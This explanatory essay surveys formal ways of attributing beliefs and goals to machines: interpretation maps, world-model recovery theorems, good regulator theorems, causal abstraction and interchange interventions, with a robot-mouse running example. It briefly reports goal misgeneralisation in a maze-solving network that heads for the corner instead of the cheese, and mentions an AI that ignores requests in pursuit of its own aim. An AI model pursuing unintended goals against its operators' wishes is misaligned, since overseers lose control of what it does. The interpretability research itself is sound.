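The definition ties each belief to a particular state of the machine, but it does not tie the goal to any one state. The machine never receives the rewards and need not store them. In Biehl and Virgo's example, based on a problem that Sondik solved in 1978, the machine stores one number between 0 and 1. Under the map, this number represents the probability that the world is in the first of two states. The machine gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. The rewards in the problem are 4, −4, 0 and −3, but the machine reflects them only in this cut-off.

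Both conditions compare the machine only with the observer's *κ*, not with the machine's real surroundings, so the modelled world doesn't have to match the real one. Biehl and Virgo intend this, because a sound reasoner moved to an unfamiliar place may reach false conclusions without reasoning any worse.

### One counter, two goals

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) introduced interpretation maps. One of its examples is a machine that stores only the difference between how often it has received two kinds of input. We can adapt this example by giving the mouse in the middle of the three squares a counter, *n*, which starts at zero. A smell of cheese from the right adds one, and a smell from the left subtracts one. The mouse heads right when *n* is positive and left otherwise.

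For the hidden world, take a piece of cheese that stays on one side, with even odds at the start, and suppose each smell comes from the cheese's side with probability *q*. The belief attached to each state is then

$$P(\text{cheese on the right} \mid n) = \frac{q^n}{q^n + (1-q)^n}$$

This obeys Bayes' rule in every state, because a smell from the right multiplies the weight on "right" by *q* and the weight on "left" by 1 − *q*, and adding one to *n* has the same effect. A smell from the left reverses this change. The mouse therefore loses nothing by forgetting the order and total number of smells.

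If smells are 80% reliable, *n* = 1 means an 80% belief that the cheese is on the right, and *n* = 2 means 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the mouse gets a reward of 1 whenever it heads towards the cheese, the best action is to head for the more likely side, and at *n* = 0 either side will do. The mouse always does this, so it is a consistent cheese-seeker.

But suppose the observer takes smells to be only 20% reliable, perhaps because of a draught that usually carries them round to the wrong side. The formula still obeys Bayes' rule, and every belief is reversed:

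| Counter | Mouse heads | Belief in "right" if smells are 80% reliable | Belief in "right" if smells are 20% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Left | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | Left | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | Right | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | Right | 94% | 6% |

The mouse now heads right exactly when it thinks the cheese is probably on the left. If its reward is 1 for heading *away* from the cheese, it again takes the best action in every state, so the same counter with the same wiring is also a consistent cheese-avoider.

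Behaviour alone could not separate a mouse that wants cheese from one that loathes it and is wrong about where it is, and here the ambiguity survives complete knowledge of the mechanism. The internal states fix the belief and the goal only as a pair. They don't even fix how confident the cheese-seeker is. Any reliability above 50% would do, and at 60% a count of 2 means a belief of only 69%. (At exactly 50% the smells carry no information, the belief never moves, and either direction is as good as the other.)

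This also makes it harder to say what an engineer has edited. If someone crosses the wires so that the mouse heads left when *n* is positive, we would naturally say that they turned a cheese-seeker into a cheese-avoider. But we could equally say that the mouse still seeks cheese and now thinks its nose points the wrong way, since the edit has the same effect under either description.

The actual environment has to decide between the two interpretations. If smells come from the cheese's side 80% of the time, the cheese-seeker has an accurate model and the cheese-avoider has a badly wrong one that further smelling won't correct. Dennett's rule of attributing true beliefs unless there is a special reason not to then favours the cheese-seeker. But the answer depends on which environment one uses. If a fan in the room makes 80% of smells come from the wrong side, the mouse will usually walk away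 from the cheese. Judged by this room alone, it is a cheese-avoider with accurate beliefs. If the mouse grew up in rooms without fans, it seems much more sensible to say that it wants the cheese and is misled by the fan. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that a wider context of this sort, such as a designer's intention or natural selection, could decide between interpretations when the machine's own workings cannot.

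The mouse can also be consistent but wrong about something other than smells. Suppose the counter has reached 50 when somebody moves the cheese to the left. If smells are 80% reliable, the counter now falls by 0.6 per smell on average, so the mouse keeps heading right for about 83 more smells. This is reasonable under its model, in which the cheese never moves.

The definition is also strict in requiring exact Bayesian updating. Under this model of smells, a mouse whose counter stopped at 10 would fail, because another smell from the right should make it more confident but can't. Its belief would then be off by less than one part in a million. Real brains and neural networks will hardly ever pass such a test, and Biehl and Virgo leave approximate reasoning out of their definition.

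### Putting the goal into the beliefs

An observer can interpret the smell counter as having either a false belief or a reversed goal. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) found a subtler way to exchange beliefs for goals. They treat the believed environment and the goal as a single object, an environment that sends a success signal the agent cannot see. The agent's goal is for success to happen at least once.

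In one of their examples, there is a 90% chance that the agent succeeds on the first step and enters environment X, and a 10% chance that it fails and enters environment Y. The agent can't tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The best choice is B, because in X the agent has already succeeded, so its next action makes no difference there.

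An observer who sees the agent choose B could say that it correctly thinks it is probably in X and doesn't care about succeeding twice. The observer could instead say that the agent wants success from now on and is sure it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that an observer can always maintain the second account by using a rule they call value-laden filtering, in which the attributed belief updates on both the inputs and the assumption that the agent has not yet succeeded. With unlimited memory and computing power, an agent that was optimal under the old belief is always optimal under the new one. So even an observer who insists on orderly updating can choose whether to put part of the goal into the beliefs.

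Consistency is also easy to achieve. McGregor and colleagues prove that for any deterministic behaviour there is a believed world and a goal that make it the only optimal behaviour. The goal again rewards only what the system does. They doubt that explaining a real agent this way will often be useful, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another.

### Recovering a world model from choices

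All these trades depend on the observer not knowing the goal, so an observer who can set the goal can identify the agent's beliefs much more easily. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to pursue enough multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's policy without examining the agent's internals.

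The agent takes as input a goal, which is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then in the next step reach the hall", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth *d* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth *d*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate.

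The environment must also have finitely many states, at least two actions, and rules that never change, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must see the state completely and never choose at random.

The procedure recovers the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot mouse on the ice lands in the right-hand square 75% of the time when it tries to go right from the middle. The observer doesn't know this figure and wants to learn it from the mouse.

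1. Give the mouse an either-or goal about its next 20 tries at going right from the middle. It can *either* step right first and then land in the right-hand square at most *k* times, *or* step left first and then land there more than *k* times.
2. Watch only the first step, which shows which bet the mouse has taken.
3. Repeat with larger values of *k* until the mouse switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*".
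4. Divide the value of *k* at the switch by 20.

The chance of at most 14 successes is 38%, and the chance of at most 15 is 59%. A perfect mouse therefore switches at *k* = 15, and 15/20 gives the right answer, 0.75. A mouse with a failure rate of 40% may take the worse bet when the two are close, so it could switch anywhere from 14 to 16, which gives an estimate between 0.70 and 0.80. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

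In general, if *P* is the true probability of an outcome and *P̂* is the estimate, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(d-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal of twenty tries has depth 41, with one sub-goal for the first step and two for each try. For the mouse that fails 40% of the time, the bound is 0.125 with 20 tries and 0.025 with 500. Even a poor performer needs an accurate model if it can pursue long goals. A mouse that manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 500 tries still has to know the probability to within about 0.06.

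An agent needs no world model if each of its goals has to come true in the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that, in this case, nobody can learn anything about the probabilities of different outcomes from even a perfect agent's choices. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

The recovered model can also miss rare events. If the mouse falls through the ice once in a hundred tries, 20 tries will probably include no fall, and the procedure will estimate the probability as zero. An agent can satisfy the theorem without knowing about sufficiently rare outcomes, and these may matter most to anyone hoping to use a recovered model to check an AI's plans.

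Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked. With goals of up to depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. These agents planned with an explicit model they had learned, which the procedure had no access to. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, while the claim about agents built without an explicit model rests on the proof.

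### What kind of model the theorem finds

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner, and it would contain the model in the sense that someone could calculate the probabilities from it.

The recovered model also describes the real environment, because the proof assumes that the agent actually succeeds. To recover the agent's own world model, including its mistakes, one can instead assume that the agent is nearly optimal according to that model. The same procedure and bound then apply. A mouse that thought it landed on the right 90% of the time would switch bets at 18 rather than 15, and an observer who had measured the ice would know that the mouse was overconfident.

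The observer cannot learn what the agent wants from any of this. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The theorem covers the remaining case, deriving a world model from a policy and a goal, so the observer must already know the goal. For such an agent the goal is clearly a separate object, because one can replace it and still recover the same probabilities, but the theorem assumes this separation rather than proving it. An assistant that carries out whatever it is asked comes fairly close to meeting the assumption. The assumption fails for a mouse that only ever wants cheese, which will not take bets about where it lands, and for an AI system that has its own aim and ignores the request.

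*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent may now choose at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. At one half, it could toss a coin over every bet and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise, each a choice between two fixed sequences. For instance, the mouse on the ice would rather bet on four successes in a row (32%) than on one failure (25%), but it prefers one failure to five successes in a row (24%). Those two choices alone place the probability of success between 0.724 and 0.755.

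The result also covers agents with a limited view of their surroundings, or none at all. Even a blind agent must know its world, but this depends on how Cifuentes phrases the goals. They are about the real states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. There is also no time limit, so after the first step the agent can wander at random and still complete the 20 tries eventually. It needs knowledge of the world only to choose the better bet. If the goals were about what the agent *observes*, a blind agent would need no model of the world, since it would observe the same thing under every policy. The theorem may therefore guarantee much less for AI systems whose goals concern their own observations.

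### Good regulators

The cybernetics researchers Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made a similar claim much earlier, in a 1970 theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within bounds, as a thermostat does with a room. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators and assumes that they know the system's state perfectly. The theorem's definition of a model is also weak. Richens and colleagues object that even a regulator that did the same thing in every state could count as a model.

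*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every good regulator, including those that see only part of their environment. Its interpretation map assigns each internal state a list of possibilities instead of probabilities.

For example, suppose a thermostat has two states, "on" and "off". The room gains a degree per step when the heater is on and loses one when it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 22 degrees or more, and on when it reads 20 or less. The observer first chooses which conditions are good, say any temperature from 19 to 25, and then looks for a set of good combinations of thermostat state and room temperature that the system never leaves. One such set is a loop: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22, off at 21, then on at 20 again.

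An observer can read the thermostat's beliefs from this loop. When the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 21 or 22. These beliefs update sensibly. If the room is at 20 or 21 with the heater on, it must warm to 21 or 22, and a reading of 22 then rules out 21. The thermostat switches off and believes "21 or 22", which is vaguer than it could be but still true, and the definition allows forgetting. In every state, the thermostat also believes that its goal is met. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can construct such an interpretation of it.

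The beliefs attributed to the thermostat depend on which set the observer chooses. The largest set that works includes every temperature from 19 to 24 degrees when the thermostat is on and from 20 to 25 when it is off, and with that set the thermostat seems far less sure of the temperature. The observer has even more freedom in choosing the goal. Any range that includes 20 to 22 degrees would have worked, so the thermostat is equally a good regulator for "between 19 and 25" and "above freezing". Virgo and colleagues accept this, and describe the good set as something the observer imposes on the system. The theorem derives beliefs from a given goal, but it doesn't show how to derive a goal from beliefs.

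*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) defines a good regulator without using a good set. A regulator is good if it makes the system's output simpler, meaning that the shortest program that could produce the output is shorter than it would be without the regulator. The more it simplifies the output, the more the mathematics favours regulators that share a lot of information with the system. Ruffini adds that a regulator behaves as if it were trying to make the output's description as short as possible. This goal is much too general to identify what a particular device is for. A room that stays at 5 degrees is about as easy to describe as one that stays at 21, so the goal would not distinguish a cold store from a living room.

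A system also needs very little to have a model in Virgo and colleagues' sense. Their own example is a doorstop, which has only one state. They use their theorem to attribute to it an unchanging belief that the door is somewhere it ought to be. They compare it with a detective, who has to update her beliefs with every clue to solve the case. They consider the doorstop's model trivial and the detective's real, but they don't yet have a way to measure how trivial a model is. The counting mouse is closer to the detective, because its belief changes with each smell and its next move depends on the updated belief.

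## Checking the match by intervening

An interpretation map assigns a belief to each state of a machine, and a researcher can draw one up without intervening on the machine. A researcher who can overwrite the machine's states can test the map further. For example, if one state of a robot mouse means that the goal is on the right, then putting the mouse into that state should make it go right, wherever the goal is.

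Causal abstraction makes this test precise. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. The detailed model might be a neural network with a variable for every unit, and the simple one might be "work out where the goal is, then go there". Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave an influential definition in 2019. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to variables that a network spreads over many units.

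### Aligning two models

An alignment specifies which parts of the two models correspond. For each variable *X* in the simple model, it includes a group of variables in the detailed model and a function that converts the group's values into a value of *X*. The groups cannot overlap, and some variables in the detailed model may not belong to any group.

Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and treating several values as one. They illustrate the third with a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the target is crimson, the bird pecks, but saying that *crimson* caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's worry that one can always describe a goal more finely, because a finer description is worse if it adds distinctions that don't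 affect what the system does.

The functions together give a translation *τ* from states of the detailed model *L* to states of the simple model *H*. They also give a translation *ω* from interventions on *L* to interventions on *H*. *H* is an abstraction of *L* if, for every input *x* and every intervention *i* that has a translation,

$$\tau(L_i(x)) = H_{\omega(i)}(\tau(x))$$

We can check the match by computing a result in two ways and comparing them. The first way is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the simple model's terms. The second is to translate the input and the intervention first, then run the simple model. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) calls any mismatch between the two results "abstraction error".

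### Where the goal is

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) works through an example with a tiny network, which we can adapt to a robot mouse. The goal is on the mouse's left or right, and a door on the right is open or shut. The mouse should go right if the goal is there and the door is open, and otherwise stay put. The simple model has one variable for the goal's side and another for whether the door is open.

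The network receives *x*₁ = 1 if the goal is on the right and *x*₂ = 1 if the door is open, with 0 for the alternatives. Its two hidden units mix these inputs by rotating them through 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

The mouse goes right if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8.

| Goal | Door | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Open | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | Goes right |
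| Right | Shut | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | Stays |
| Left | Open | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | Stays |
| Left | Shut | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays |

The mouse always does the right thing, and a researcher might guess that *h*₁ stands for where the goal is and *h*₂ for the door. An interchange intervention tests this guess by copying an internal state from one run of the network (the source) into another (the base). Suppose the door is open in both runs, and the goal is on the left in the base and on the right in the source. In the simple model, copying "where the goal is" makes the mouse go right. In the network, copying *h*₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the mouse stays where it is. The guess is therefore wrong, even though the network and the simple model agree on every ordinary input.

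Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network does what the simple model predicts. There are sixteen pairs of base and source here, and the guess about *h*₁ fails only for the pair just described, so it scores 94%. That score is less impressive given that a mouse that never moved would score 75%, since the correct prediction in twelve of the sixteen cases is that the mouse stays put.

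The network does keep track of where the goal is, but across both units at once. Rotating the hidden units back through 20 degrees gives

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2 \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$$

Now *y*₁ equals *x*₁ and *y*₂ equals *x*₂. If the researcher copies *y*₁ from the source and converts the result back into hidden units, the sum is 1.88 and the mouse goes right. All sixteen swaps succeed. "Where the goal is" therefore corresponds to a direction in the network's activation space, not to a unit.

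With copying, the researcher also doesn't have to decide what a value such as *y*₁ = 0.5 would mean, because every copied value comes from a run in which the goal's position was known. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) notes that the accuracy score therefore doesn't need a complete map between the two sets of variables.

A probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations, would not be enough to check the match. Suppose a third hidden unit recorded the goal's location but nothing downstream used it. A probe could read the location perfectly from that unit, yet copying the unit's value would never change where the mouse goes.

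### Searching for the direction

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so distributed alignment search, a method introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions each abstract variable may occupy. The program then rotates the activations from a base run and a source run, copies the chosen dimensions from the source into the base, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It compares the output with the simple model's answer and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch. It repeats this over many pairs of runs to find the best rotation it can, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

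One test of the method used a network that receives four objects in two pairs and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One natural algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the search found an alignment with this algorithm that scored 100%, while a search limited to groups of individual units reached only 60%. A different algorithm that only stored the first object scored about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

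A perfect score can still mislead about what a network stores. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. The layer they searched held the two differing words rather than the relation between them, but their first search seemed to find a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "dog" implies "mammal". They discovered this when a second search split the variable almost perfectly into one part for each word. They could not split the "first pair matches" variable from the matching task in the same way, which suggests that the network had computed the match.

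A variable for "the goal is to my right" might actually be two stored positions, the goal's and the mouse's, which later layers compare. An engineer would want to know this before editing it, because changing the goal's position would send the mouse to a different place, while changing the mouse's position would make it wrong about where it was starting from.

### What copying leaves open

Copying *y*₁ from one run into another changes where the mouse believes the goal is, so this intervention locates a belief. The mouse's tendency to go to that place lies in the weights and the threshold of 1.8, which are the same in every run, so copying them between runs has no effect. Interchange interventions can therefore locate a goal only in a system that pursues different goals in different runs, as an assistant does when its instructions change.

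Interventions also do not settle whether the counting mouse seeks cheese or avoids it. If a researcher copies a count of 2 into a run where the count was −1, the mouse goes right instead of left. Both descriptions predict the result of this swap and every other, because they differ in what the counter means and in how the mouse acts on it, and these two differences cancel out.

### When two parts make one agent

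To investigate a goal that stays fixed, one can change the circumstances instead and see how the system's policy adapts. Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to this case. In a *mechanised abstraction*, the interventions change mechanisms, such as how slippery the ice is, and the translation *ω* turns a change in the detailed mechanisms into a change in the simple ones. The condition is

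$$\mathbb{P}_{S(\tilde M;\,\tilde y)}(\tau(V)) = \mathbb{P}_{S(\tilde M^*;\,\omega(\tilde y))}(V^*)$$

Here *ỹ* is the change, *V* is the set of ordinary variables, and asterisks mark the simple model. *S* is the set of solutions, the combinations of mechanisms that are consistent with one another once every agent has responded. Both models must give the same probabilities after any change that has a translation. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible setting of the simple model's mechanisms can be produced by some change to the detailed model.

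Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor-critic system. Neither of its two parts has reward as its goal, but Kenton and colleagues suggested that the two could also be modelled as one reward-seeking agent. They gave no argument for why this coarser model was legitimate, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is.

Suppose the mouse on the ice has a critic and an actor. Let *s*ₐ be the probability that action *a* lands the mouse in the right-hand square, and let *r*_L and *r*_R be the probabilities of finding cheese on the left and right. The critic's utility is minus the squared error of its prediction, so its best prediction for an action is the average reward:

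$$q(a) = (1 - s_a)\,r_L + s_a\,r_R$$

With the usual numbers, the prediction is 0.70 for going right and 0.30 for going left. The actor's utility is this prediction, so it picks "right". If the cheese is usually on the left, the predictions swap and the actor picks "left".

The coarse model leaves out the critic and has a single agent that picks the action with the higher average reward. Substituting the critic's formula into the actor's rule gives this agent. The action is the same in both models for every setting of the ice and the cheese, so the coarse model is a strong mechanised abstraction. It also explains why the whole system has an incentive to influence where the mouse ends up, although the usual graphical test, applied to the detailed model, finds no such incentive in either the actor or the critic.

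The equations assume that the critic is right about both actions, but its own utility doesn't require this, because only the prediction for the action taken is compared with a real reward. If the critic correctly predicts 0.30 for going left but wrongly predicts 0.20 for going right, the actor always goes left, and the critic's error about going right never lowers its utility. The mouse then gets cheese 30% of the time when it could have had it 70% of the time, even though each part does its job perfectly. A real system has to try both actions to avoid this.

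Nothing in the coarse model corresponds to tampering with the critic, either. If an engineer makes the critic overrate going left, the actor will go left, and the coarse model can't explain why. "It seeks reward" validly describes the whole system when the ice or the cheese changes, but not when somebody alters the system's parts.

### Groups that are not agents

Two agents with the same goal cannot always be modeled as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If each makes the best response to the other, they can get stuck on 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both, so the one-agent model fails. It becomes valid if each agent chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt.

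They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent at the higher level of a strong mechanised abstraction if two conditions hold. First, the parts that make up the group's decision all have fixed mechanisms, which no change elsewhere in the model affects. Second, the simple model preserves every distinction in the information that feeds into the decision. Under these conditions, the group's policy is fixed too.

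The second requirement matters when an observer's model merges different inputs. For example, a frozen mouse might go right after a strong smell and left after a faint one, while the observer's model records both as "smell". If strong smells rise from 20% to 80% of the total, the mouse goes right after 80% of smells instead of 20%, so its policy appears to have changed even though its rule hasn't. Any simple description of a team of frozen language models would have to compress their messages drastically, so the theorem would rarely rule out agency for the team.

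### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the same idea to their simulation, in which 1,000 citizens across five countries vote on pollution, to see whether each country can count as one agent. After each change to the citizens' preferences, the detailed model computes an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own vote.

The simple model has only five agents. Each country has a utility function of the same form as a citizen's, and its best level of pollution is

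$$q = \frac{A}{2B} - \frac{D}{B}\,Q$$

where *Q* is the world's total and *A*, *B* and *D* describe the country's preferences. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to the citizens' preferences, so that it learned to translate them into changes in *A*/*B* for each country. They then tested the predicted pollution on 500 new sets. The baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the changes.

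| Voting rule | How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Maximises its citizens' total utility, with payments that reward honest reports | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | Takes the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | Follows one citizen chosen at random | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

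The first result was guaranteed to be good because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a function of the same form. Each country is therefore exactly an agent under this rule, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting's success is more interesting because it wasn't guaranteed. The random dictator rule fails partly because a lottery is hard to predict. Once the dictator is known, the country behaves like an agent with that citizen's goal.

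The two successes are also weaker evidence for collective goals than they appear from the percentages. For any five pollution levels, solving the equation gives values of *A*/*B* that reproduce them exactly, whatever the countries were doing. The neural network can also use changes in every country to set the preferences of one. Its low error shows that pollution responds predictably, and a network that predicted pollution directly, without using preferences, might have done as well. A harder test would be to infer each country's preferences only from what happened to its own citizens.

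### A map that fits everything

An overly flexible translation causes even more trouble inside neural networks. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any invertible map in place of a rotation, interchange interventions cannot distinguish between algorithms at all. Every algorithm that solves a task is then a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

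1. The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
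5. The network gives the right answers.

They argue that these are reasonable. For example, they show that a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost surely satisfies the second when its weights are random, if we ignore rounding.

Intervening can rule out an algorithm even if it always gives the correct action. For the robot mouse, one such algorithm first works out whether *exactly one* of two things is true: the goal is on the right, or the door is open. The mouse then goes right if the goal is on the right and the answer is "no". If the network worked this way, copying a "no" from a run with the goal on the left and the door shut into a run with the goal on the right and the door shut would send the mouse right. No rotation achieves this, because the sum of the hidden units never exceeds 1.35 whatever direction is copied, and the mouse needs 1.8 to go right.

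An unrestricted map can easily make all sixteen swaps succeed by relabeling each of the network's four hidden states with the answer, "yes" or "no", and the side the goal is on. The base run has the label "yes, right", and the swap changes it to "no, right". That label belongs to the state with the goal on the right and the door open, so the map converts it back into that state and the mouse goes right. But the map, not the network, calculated the answer to that odd question and then looked up a state that would produce the desired action.

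Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick the right one. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm scored 100% on models of every size, even when their weights were still random. Those random models could not do the task, which violates the proof's fifth assumption, so the experiment covered a case that the proof does not.

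In the largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about 3,000 steps. A linear map came close to a perfect score only once training was complete.

### Which maps to allow

The obvious reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Geiger and colleagues had already tested their method on random networks, where its accuracy rose above chance only when the hidden layer was vastly larger than the input. On Pythia, the linear results also roughly follow what the model can do, as a measure of what it has learned should. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. They add that even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so the map may have computed part of the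 answer.

The restriction is also risky if networks store some things non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that do so when they learn to repeat sequences, but reports no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues see more evidence of non-linearity, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "non-linear". No single direction represents the day, but the circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can isolate that plane so that an intervention can copy everything in it.

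Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of them find "parasitic" features, which link causally unrelated parts of a network to imitate the variable the researcher was looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were not expressive enough for some tasks, but adding a more general linear step made spurious pathways more likely. The paper recommends using the more expressive maps where simple ones fail, and checking carefully for parasitic features. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under every corresponding intervention, this doesn't show where in the network each abstract variable is.

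A second reply is to test the map on cases unlike its training data. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and the map in the proof depends on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. This seems the more promising reply, since a map that has memorised answers should fail on new material whatever its form. But the new cases must differ in some important way, because the flexible maps generalised well to new sentences with familiar names.

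Researchers also need to check how informative a claim is. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out that a simple model with no internal structure is always faithful, because it contains no claim that could fail. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers. A simple model that adds all three in one step scored perfectly in every layer, including early ones where the numbers were still separate. Hypotheses about which two numbers the network added first were more informative but only partly accurate in the middle layers. They therefore use different simple models for different inputs and report how many inputs have an informative explanation at a given level of accuracy.

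The claim that the robot mouse stores the goal's location along a particular direction in its internal state is specific enough to be proven wrong. A researcher could test it by learning the direction in some mazes, trying it in mazes with a different layout, and repeating the search on an untrained copy of the network. A vaguer claim, such as that the mouse's internal state determines where it goes, would pass every test whether or not the mouse represented a goal.

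## Looking for goals inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for goals in several trained networks using readouts and interventions. A readout shows that researchers can work out a fact, such as where the cheese is, from a network's activations. An intervention shows that changing those activations changes what the network does. Readouts are easier to obtain, but a network may carry information that it never uses.

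### A network that looked for cheese

The search began with a real version of the mouse in the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its trainers did not intend.

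Mini and colleagues first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted which way it would go with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the straight-line and walking distances from the split to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict its choice even after they controlled for walking distance. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracts the network more than cheese at the far end of a long corridor, even if both are the same number of steps away. Straight-line distance wouldn't matter to an agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly.

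About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test this interpretation, they replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The network's most likely action where the routes diverge changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

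They also edited the channels by hand. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value often sent the network past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze, though this didn't work for every square. They measured control by averaging the probability of each step on the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

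It seems more accurate to say that these channels represent where the cheese is than to say, as Mini and colleagues do, that they represent a goal. A network that fled from cheese would need the same information, so whatever makes this network approach the cheese must lie in the later layers. One of their results also suggests that later layers determine whether the network goes to a location these channels represent. When they copied in activations for cheese near the top-right corner, the network went there, but it ignored activations for cheese far from the corner, just as it often ignores real cheese in such places.

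In another experiment, which came closer to editing the attraction itself, Mini and colleagues took the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted the activations for the same maze without it. Subtracting the resulting "cheese vector" while the network ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the vector made no difference, which is odd if it represents how strongly the network is drawn to cheese. The researchers report that subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, so this edit too probably changes what the network detects. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

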